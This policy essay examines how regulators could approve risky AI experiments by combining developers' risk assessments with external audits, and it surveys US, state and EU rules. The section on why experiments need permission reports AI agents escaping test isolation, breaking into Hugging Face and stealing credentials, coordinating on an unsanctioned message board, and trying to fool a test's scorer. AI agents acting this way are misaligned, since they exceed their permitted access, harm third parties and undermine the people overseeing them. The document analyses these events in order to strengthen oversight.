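# Regulator approval of AI experiments: combining developers' risk assessments with external audits

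## What it means for a regulator to approve an AI experiment

Under an approval system for AI experiments, a company may not begin certain work on an AI model until a public regulator permits it. "Experiment" here covers training runs (the long computations that produce models), tests of a model, and a company's internal use of one, if the activity could itself cause harm, whether or not the public ever gets to use the model.

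Approval involves three parties. The developer is the company that wants to run the experiment, in practice a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, though each law sets its own threshold for which companies qualify. The auditor is a person or organisation outside the company who examines its claims and practices and gives a reasoned opinion on them. The regulator is the public body that reads the developer's assessment and the auditor's report, then decides whether to approve the experiment.

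The idea of regulator approval comes from older industries. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modeled on American aircraft certification, defines "approval regulation" as any scheme in which a firm cannot legally sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on safety tests. An aircraft maker proposes a design to the Federal Aviation Administration, agrees on ground and flight tests with the agency, and may produce the aircraft once the agency has verified the results. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applies approval earlier, at the start of a training run. The developer would argue in writing that the run is acceptably safe, outside assessors would examine the argument, and in time a regulator might have to approve the run in advance, as regulators already do for some high-risk biological experiments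 and for rocket launches. Rocket launches are the better comparison because a launch can hurt people on the ground whether or not the satellite reaches orbit, and the regulator has to decide before anyone knows how the flight will go.

### One application, from filing to conditions

Suppose a frontier developer wants to measure how well a new model can break into computer systems, with the model's usual refusals switched off so that the test doesn't underestimate its ability. The test is on the regulator's list of experiments that need approval, so the developer files an application describing the model, the test, the machines and the dates. The developer also submits an internal risk assessment, which sets out what the experiment could do, how likely harm is and what limits it. In the external audit, an auditor with access to the developer's records, staff and systems reviews this assessment,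 repeats some of the checks, and reports which claims held up and which it couldn't test. The regulator compares both documents against a risk threshold, the level of estimated risk above which it refuses approval. It may turn the application down, ask for more evidence, or approve with conditions. For example, it might require a monitoring system to watch every run and a hold point after the first hundred tasks, where the developer must stop until it gets fresh permission. If the developer later swaps in a stronger model, the approval no longer covers the experiment and the developer has to apply again.

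Proposals differ in the details. Under the *Certified Safe* proposal, a developer would need a training authorisation before starting. It would record the model's specifications, a timetable, estimates of how the model's abilities will develop, and safety and security measures that the regulator has checked. During training, the developer and regulator would write down the requirements for a lawful release and plan an experiment to prove that each one is met. The final permission would carry duties that continue after release.

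The developer may write its assessment as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Builders and operators of nuclear plants already have to produce safety cases. The audit report should carry an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence the audit supports given its access and depth. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels, ranging from one where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to one where it could rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the two highest levels not yet feasible. Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that an auditor is competent and independent. Some companies also have internal auditors, employees who do similar checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*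 (2025) describes them as reporting directly to the board or management body, which gives them some independence from the teams they check but not from the company.

### Approval and other forms of oversight

Approval differs from other kinds of oversight in that the experiment must wait until the government approves it, rather than going ahead if the government does nothing.

Registration only requires a developer to notify the government. For example, a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above a set amount of computation. A published safety plan commits a developer to writing down its precautions and following them. Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to a summary by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. With voluntary certification, a developer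 can choose not to take part. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) recommends the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has independent standards and long experience in testing how products fail. Liability makes a developer answer for harm after it happens. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) compares this to publishing, where a publisher answers for a defamatory book but doesn't have to show it to a censor first.

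Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate proposals in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, and conclude that the categories are malleable. For example, a regulator that must object by a deadline or lose the chance runs something between a register and an approval system. The US Food and Drug Administration was in this position from 1938, when Congress first required evidence of safety for new medicines but gave the agency only 60 days to refuse one. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962.

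Auditing by itself does not amount to approval either, because an auditor's opinion cannot stop an experiment unless a rule gives it that effect. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

### Why the experiment needs permission, and not only the release

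Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly tested frontier models through external interfaces before release. These tests reveal little about how a company runs its models internally, which is where the problems began in July 2026.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that work through a task by themselves) to measure how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents ran in computing environments that should have kept them apart from one another and off the internet, but some got out. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident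 and the road ahead* (2026). No human directed them to do so. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which later joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

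OpenAI was slow to notice its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own test only after an internal alert on 19 July, and the company acknowledged this publicly on 21 July. In late May, one team had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the board, and testing resumed.

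A rule covering only released products would not have applied to the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI (2026), in an update to its first public statement, described as an internal research prototype never intended for public release. The test was also more dangerous than ordinary use, because the company had left off many of its public products' safeguards to see what the models could do. When OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacked infrastructure in the same kind of test, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold once the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. The choice of tasks also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed on their message board came from that unsolved set. An assessment of the model alone would have left out two parts of the experiment, the missing safeguards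 and the possibly impossible tasks.

It is harder to say whether prior approval would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had tested the isolation of its environments, but the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws in third-party software. A careful assessment, and a careful audit of it, could both have judged the isolation sound. A regulator might still have made a difference by requiring monitoring as a condition of approval, which it could have done without knowing about the flaws. OpenAI already had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI had by then studied the incident and improved its monitoring in response.

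Besides the July incident, METR had documented dozens more cases of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Lorica reports that in September 2026 another internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and that the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

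Unreleased models carry other dangers as well. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gets the trained model without paying to train it, and *Certified Safe* points out that this can happen as soon as training ends. Developers also use their strongest models in their own research. A regulator could require approval at several points. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers permission to train a model, to release its weights, and to offer access to it over the internet. It adds that misaligned AI is a danger in research as well as in development.

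A regulator that decides before training, rather than before release, has no test results from the finished model. Belfield observes that people often learn what a model can do only after training it. Governments therefore fall back on rough proxies such as the amount of computation.

### Why two assessors and a regulator

The developer knows its model, staff and computers better than anyone else, but it also benefits if the regulator approves the experiment. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that the company can meet a launch date. Even without dishonesty, a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. An outside auditor has a smaller stake in the decision, though how much smaller depends on who pays for the audit. The auditor also usually sees far less of the company.

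In the July inquiry, neither OpenAI's account nor that of Wijk and colleagues would have been enough by itself for a regulator deciding whether such tests could safely resume. OpenAI first said the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment from the company, found a different motive in the agents' recorded reasoning. But they had only six days on the premises and looked mainly at a single week of events, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The history going back to May came from the company.

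One way to narrow the gap is to use embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside a developer with continuing access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these evaluators have access to the same information as employees doing similar work. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the arrangement.

Unlike the developer and the auditor, the regulator has the legal authority to refuse an experiment, but it has few people who can judge the evidence unaided. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation in general, expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough experts, and Guha and colleagues found no US agency with the position or the resources to audit AI systems itself. The regulator therefore relies on private auditors for expertise and has to trust their independence and accuracy, both of which Guha and colleagues call notoriously difficult to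 secure. The worst outcome is capture, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Even an honest auditor may fall behind, because frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

### The main objection

Critics of prior approval argue that it slows useful work. Castro notes that developers often measure their cycles in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to approve a new aircraft. Waiting for permission would also add uncertainty and expense and open technical decisions to political pressure, while foreign competitors kept working. Castro proposes that the government instead test models with the companies and develop safeguards against particular risks. Approval may also protect incumbents,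 because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors. Guha and colleagues warn that some proposals could strengthen powerful firms and reduce competition even where they serve a legitimate public purpose.

Castro is writing about permission to release. The complaint about delay is in one respect stronger for experiments, because some of the experiments needing approval would themselves be safety work. OpenAI ran the July test partly to decide what safeguards its models needed before release, and a long wait for approval would also have delayed that decision.

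Belfield replies that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost little compared with the run itself. This is reasonably convincing for training, which already requires months of planning beforehand. It also partly answers the worry about incumbents, since a high computation threshold exempts small firms, though it offers less reassurance for a newcomer about to cross the threshold. The reply is much weaker for tests and internal use, which go on all the time. An approval system that tried to cover all of them would face the delays that Castro predicts.

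## Laws and agreements that come closest to an approval system

Governments in the United States and Europe have paid more attention to the release of AI models than to experiments on them. When their rules cover experiments at all, they mostly require a large developer to write down how it assesses risk and follow what it wrote. In June 2026 the US government went further and required one company to get a licence before foreigners could use two of its models, but it did so under export law and only after the company had released them.

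### The June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

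A developer can also ask whether a model still under development meets the definition, so officials might see some models well before release. But asking is voluntary, and the order sets no consequence for a worrying result. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) says a dangerous model could go undetected if major developers decline to take part, the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the problem. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify on the ground that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

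### The export-control letter to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department came much closer to licensing AI models when it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even a foreign employee working in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everybody.

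The procedure lacked most of the steps of an approval system. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific account of the danger. Officials had told the company only orally about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's refusals. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, but no rule specified how much weight the Commerce Department should give their results.

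Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the evidence sound weak. Mayer Brown, drawing on public reports, describes a more serious worry that the method gave access to the model's full ability to find unknown flaws and write working code to exploit them. An outside auditor could have helped settle which description was right, but the department decided alone. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

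The department relaxed the restriction in much the same way. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic's foreign employees could also use the model again. The company had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

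The letter applied to some internal work because it covered Anthropic's own staff, but its licence requirement depended on the researcher's nationality rather than the test's risk. A foreign researcher would have needed a licence to run even a harmless test on Mythos 5, while an American colleague could have run a dangerous one without anyone's approval.

The legal basis is also shaky. The department relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But in three earlier advisory opinions, it had said that remote use of software over the internet is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the regulations require a "release" of technology. Someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code,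 so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has released the technology to that person. A user can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, and the government might argue that this makes access a release. But the regulations don't treat ready-to-run software as a release of source code, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the software.

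An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department explicit power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators doubt it has that power now.

### Whether the federal arrangement amounts to licensing

OpenAI's next launch was similar, but without a letter. On 26 June the company announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, offered it first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad release.

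*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together function as a licence. It says the government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets early access and controls when the model is released to the public. Developers take part knowing what happened to Anthropic.

I find no reason to doubt the pressure.

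OpenAI almost certainly knew what had happened to its rival two weeks earlier. It is harder to justify calling this a "system", because two launches in one summer don't establish a rule, and OpenAI called its limited release a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. Applicants for a licence would normally know what to file, how long the regulator may take and where to appeal.

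Outsiders know none of this about the federal arrangement. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to enforce its request for the document, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

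Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Anthropic wants a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. The Center wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Neither proposal includes advance approval of experiments.

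### The White House accord

The September 2026 accord bears more directly on experiments because it concerns what happens inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and promised to give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into systems. They also accepted outside assessment and review by an independent committee of each company's board, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

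The companies set dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The White House listed SpaceX there in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

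Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December has met its commitment, even if the first report takes two years. The White House also didn't announce any way of enforcing the promises, which Trump called "morally binding". He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues companies for deceiving the public.

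If an auditor hired under the accord finds that a developer's test environments leak, the developer can fix them, pause the tests or carry on, and the accord gives no official the power to overrule that decision. The accord may still help prepare for an approval system, since it should leave six large companies with auditors under contract and written standards for those auditors to check compliance with.

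### California's SB 53 and the plans to strengthen it

California's SB 53 has legal force, but it leaves the main decisions to the developer. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and then convened a working group to design a different approach, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts in *SB 53* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the reasoning behind the result. The companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some means of checking it. The state also learns more about the risks before it commits itself to detailed rules that might soon be out of date.

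*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.law, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Before or when it deploys a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The summaries must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

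SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models. The framework must explain how the developer manages the risks of that use, and the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments, normally every three months. A company could therefore plan and finish a test like OpenAI's before its next summary was due. It also doesn't have to stop after an alarming assessment unless its own framework requires it to, so a company with a vague framework runs less risk of a fine than one with a strict framework.

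In November 2026 California published recommendations for going further, in the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. As summarized in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. There would be independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state would be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors without human input. California had already passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, to build up a supply of outside assessors.

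The recommendations call for outside verification to begin during training, which is the right stage for an approval system, but the published summary doesn't make anyone responsible for approving a training run.

#### AB 1, the ASSURE Act

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development would face the strongest duties, including oversight by state-assigned embedded evaluators. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports the bill, adds that the bill would count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic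 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). This would give the office real power over experiments, but a developer that had completed its assessment could go ahead unless the office noticed a danger and acted on it.

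Faster reporting would help the office notice problems. Developers would have 24 hours to report loss-of-control incidents like those in the summer of 2026, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face met SB 53's reporting threshold. Even a 24-hour limit has little effect while a developer is unaware of an incident, as OpenAI was for several days in July. Embedded evaluators might shorten that delay. It also matters whether "internal use" includes testing a model, because the July agents were taking a test, not doing ordinary work for the company.

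#### SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on the same day. The bill would restrict AI research directly, without requiring a safety assessment of each experiment. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes two limits that would start on 1 April 2027. These limits would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

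One limit caps the share of a company's computing power that can go to frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill does not yet specify the percentage. If the legislature chose 40%, a company would have to use the other 60% for something else, such as serving customers. The cap would not stop the company from using its 40% for the most dangerous experiments.

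The other limit is a waiting period after a developer last changes a model's weights. During the wait, the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security work, but couldn't use it to automate its own frontier research. The bill also leaves the length of this period blank. If it were three months, a model finished on 1 May could serve customers at once but couldn't work on its successor until 1 August. A test like the one in July would remain lawful during the wait, because the bill exempts evaluation.

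From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could slow AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing power for safety. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they also criticize it. Developers could avoid both limits by doing research with models below the 10²⁵ threshold, and better training methods keep making small models more capable. Each developer would choose how to measure its own computing power. Independent verification of the reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and until then the regulator would have no auditing power of its own. A court could order a developer to comply and fine it for each violation each day. The maximum daily fine per violation would be $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater.

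Neither bill is law. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, and lawmakers may change both texts considerably. Mowshowitz mentions another new bill, SB 11, that would impose an outright moratorium. Congress could also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would do so for three years, though nobody had formally introduced it when California's bills appeared.

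### New York and Illinois

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days that SB 53 usually allows. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Developers still make the assessment themselves and decide whether to proceed.

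Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and requires more outside scrutiny. From 2028, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, a requirement that no other state had imposed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House accord doesn't guarantee an audit that is both independent and mandatory.

But annual audits aren't timed to a company's experiments. An auditor who arrives in January can examine how the company isolated a test it ran the previous July, and perhaps get it to do better next time. To approve a test, the regulator needs an opinion before it runs. An annual audit could still save time in an approval system if it covered the company's general practices and left only the details of each experiment for a shorter check.

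### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) gives a public body stronger powers over frontier models than any American law now in force, though mainly over models on the market. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Notice can therefore reach the Commission before training ends, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply.

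Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not require an outside evaluator, but developers can show that they comply with it by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which includes outside evaluation. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or they search early and find nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

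The Code also allows a signatory to go on developing, using or selling a model only if the signatory finds the systemic risks acceptable. This comes close to the decision in an approval system, and it covers development as well as release. However, the developer makes the decision itself, using criteria from its own framework. It reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but the model can go on sale without the Office approving the report.

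The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

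The Act's main gap for experiments is its exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A prototype that a company never intends to sell, like the one mainly responsible for the July break-in, is probably exempt while it stays in the laboratory.

### How the instruments compare

None of these instruments requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before a dangerous experiment. The Commerce letter came closest in legal force, but the need for a licence depended on the user's nationality, not the experiment. Among the proposals, AB 1 is the most relevant because it would require an assessment before internal use and let an official suspend training. To turn it into an approval system, legislators would have to make the developer wait for that official's decision.

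| Instrument | What is assessed, and by whom | Stage | Who decides | After an adverse finding | Permission before an experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 (voluntary) | Cyber capabilities, by federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to partners; earlier on request | NSA director designates models; developer decides on release | No consequence in the order | No |
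| Commerce letter to Anthropic, June 2026 (since eased) | Risk of foreign access, by the Commerce Department | After release | Commerce Department | No access for foreign persons without a licence | Only for foreign users, including staff |
| White House accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | Internal controls, by the company and its auditor | Ongoing; no date for finishing an audit | Company | No enforcement mechanism | No |
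| California SB 53 (in force) | Catastrophic risk, by the developer | By deployment; periodic summaries for internal use | Developer | Developer follows its own framework or risks a fine | No |
| California recommendations, November 2026 | Compliance with state standards, by independent verifiers | Training, development and deployment | State sets standards | Emergency shutdown | Not in the published summary |
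| California AB 1 (introduced) | Catastrophic risk, by the developer, with state-assigned evaluators at large developers | Before internal use and release | Developer, subject to state orders | State can suspend training, use or release | No |
| California SB 27 (introduced) | Use of computing power, by the developer; independent checks from October 2028 | Monthly reports | Legislature and state office set limits | Court orders and daily fines | No; a waiting period for some internal uses |
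| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety risks, by the developer | Under its published framework | Developer | Fines for violations | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large developers, by an independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | Developer | No advance veto over experiments | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force; Code voluntary) | Systemic risk, by the developer and, under the Code, outside evaluators | Mainly before and after release | Developer first; Commission can intervene | Required fixes, restriction, recall or fines | No |

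## Choosing which experiments need approval and when approval lapses

A regulator could not review every experiment that a frontier developer runs, and most are no more dangerous than products already on sale. A law requiring approval therefore needs triggers, the facts about an experiment that require the developer to apply. Existing laws and proposals mainly use four triggers: how much computation went into the model, what the model can do, what the developer plans to do with it, and how big the developer is.

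### Training computation

*Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador's 2024 paper, is an early and unusually detailed proposal that uses training computation to decide which models need approval. Any model that a company plans to train with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would pass through five phases, from the first ideas to use after release. The developer could not leave a phase until the regulator had approved a specified document or action. Salvador chose computation because it tracks risk fairly well, developers can estimate it before training, and spending on that scale is hard to hide. SB 53 uses the same threshold but omits Salvador's central requirement that developers wait for approval.

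A fixed threshold becomes outdated as better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. Salvador describes Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, as the best model of 2021. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed it.

Developers could also avoid the threshold by splitting a run. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵, saves the weights, and then does two more runs of the same size, each starting from the last set of weights. No single run reaches the threshold, but the finished model has been trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Counting all the computation behind a set of weights would prevent this, and both *Certified Safe* and SB 53 count later fine-tuning toward the total. Developers could still avoid the threshold indirectly, for example by training a small model on a large model's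 answers. Salvador would let the regulator cover models just under the threshold and those with novel designs, which would close some of the gaps but make it harder for developers to know whether they have to file.

For experiments other than training, the bigger problem is that a regulator can't tell from the amount of computation what a company does with a finished model. A rule requiring approval only for new training runs would not have covered OpenAI's July test.

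### Measured capability

The June 2026 executive order uses measured cyber capability instead, which is closer to what a regulator cares about. But somebody has to measure that capability first, and doing so may be the dangerous experiment, as it was in July. A developer could also get a low score by giving the model few attempts and poor tools, or avoid a score by delaying the test. To discourage delay, a regulator could presume that an untested model is at least as capable as the developer's strongest tested one.

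*Certified Safe* asks the developer to predict, before training, how the model will score at a series of checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), with a range of error for each. The regulator sets precautions based on these forecasts. A developer that overestimates the scores has to pay for security it doesn't need, while one that underestimates them risks a forced pause when the model does better than expected. This gives companies a reason to forecast honestly, but their forecasts may still be wrong, and Salvador concedes that existing methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly.

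### Type of activity

A list of activities suits experiments better than either of these. A reasonable list would include the largest training runs, tests with safeguards removed, agents with internet access, and using a model to develop its successor.

A rule covering "tests with safeguards removed" would have applied to the July test, but one covering "agents with internet access" would not, because OpenAI had not meant to give its agents that access. A better rule would cover agents that could do serious harm if their isolation failed, whatever access the developer intends them to have.

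Successor development is the hardest item to define. Lorica asks whether it includes using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or using an agent to run experiments and pick the best results. A broad definition would cover much of a developer's ordinary work. If the definition covered only research without human input, a company could avoid it by having an employee click "accept" after each step. Lorica suggests it would be more practical to require an evaluation of each internal model before it helps build the next one, but questions whether the company's own evaluation would be enough. Lorica finds proposals for three to nine months of public use first less persuasive, because a model in public use doesn't have access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems.

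Any list also goes out of date. Lingenfelter (2026), in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, describes the same problem in biology, where a familiar organism can acquire an unfamiliar property and fall outside the category regulators wrote for it. An AI regulator would need the power to add activities to the list quickly, and developers would need a way to get a binding answer when they were unsure whether an experiment required approval.

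### Developer size

A threshold based on revenue or research spending is easy to check from a company's accounts, and it spares small firms the paperwork. But size measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its experiments. A start-up with almost no revenue can rent enough computers to run a hazardous test on someone else's model. A large company could stay under the threshold by moving its research to a contractor or a separate firm, so the law would have to count affiliates and whoever pays for the work.

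California hasn't settled which companies to include, even for SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi co-wrote, lists that choice among the design decisions still to make. Mowshowitz rejects the complaint that California's new bills favor incumbents. He argues that their meaningful restrictions apply only to the frontier companies. That is a fair answer about who bears the burden, but it doesn't address the risk from a small company running a dangerous test.

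The triggers work best together. A regulator can use the activity list to decide whether a developer has to file, computation and capability to decide how much scrutiny is needed, and company size to decide which companies must maintain permanent arrangements such as an internal audit team.

### Four levels of review

An experiment on the list doesn't necessarily need the regulator's full attention. The following scheme is illustrative, and no law yet uses it.

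| Level | Example | What must happen before the start |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Repeating an approved test on a weaker model | The developer files a short description |
| Internal sign-off | Testing a strong model with its safeguards on and no outside connections | A named executive outside the research team signs the risk assessment |
| External audit | Giving agents limited internet access under close monitoring | An auditor reports, and the regulator has a short time to object |
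| Full approval | Testing the strongest model's hacking ability with safeguards off, or using it to develop its successor | An auditor reports, and the regulator agrees in writing |

The developer would have to propose the level, and it would have an incentive to propose a low one. Auditors and the regulator could check a random sample of the notifications and internal sign-offs. The law could treat a knowingly false classification as seriously as running an experiment without permission. If the right level is in doubt, the higher one should apply.

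### How biology sorts its experiments

Biologists in the United States have worked under a scheme like this for nearly 50 years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, issues guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA and related molecules. The guidelines sort experiments mainly by what the researcher intends to do and how dangerous the material is.

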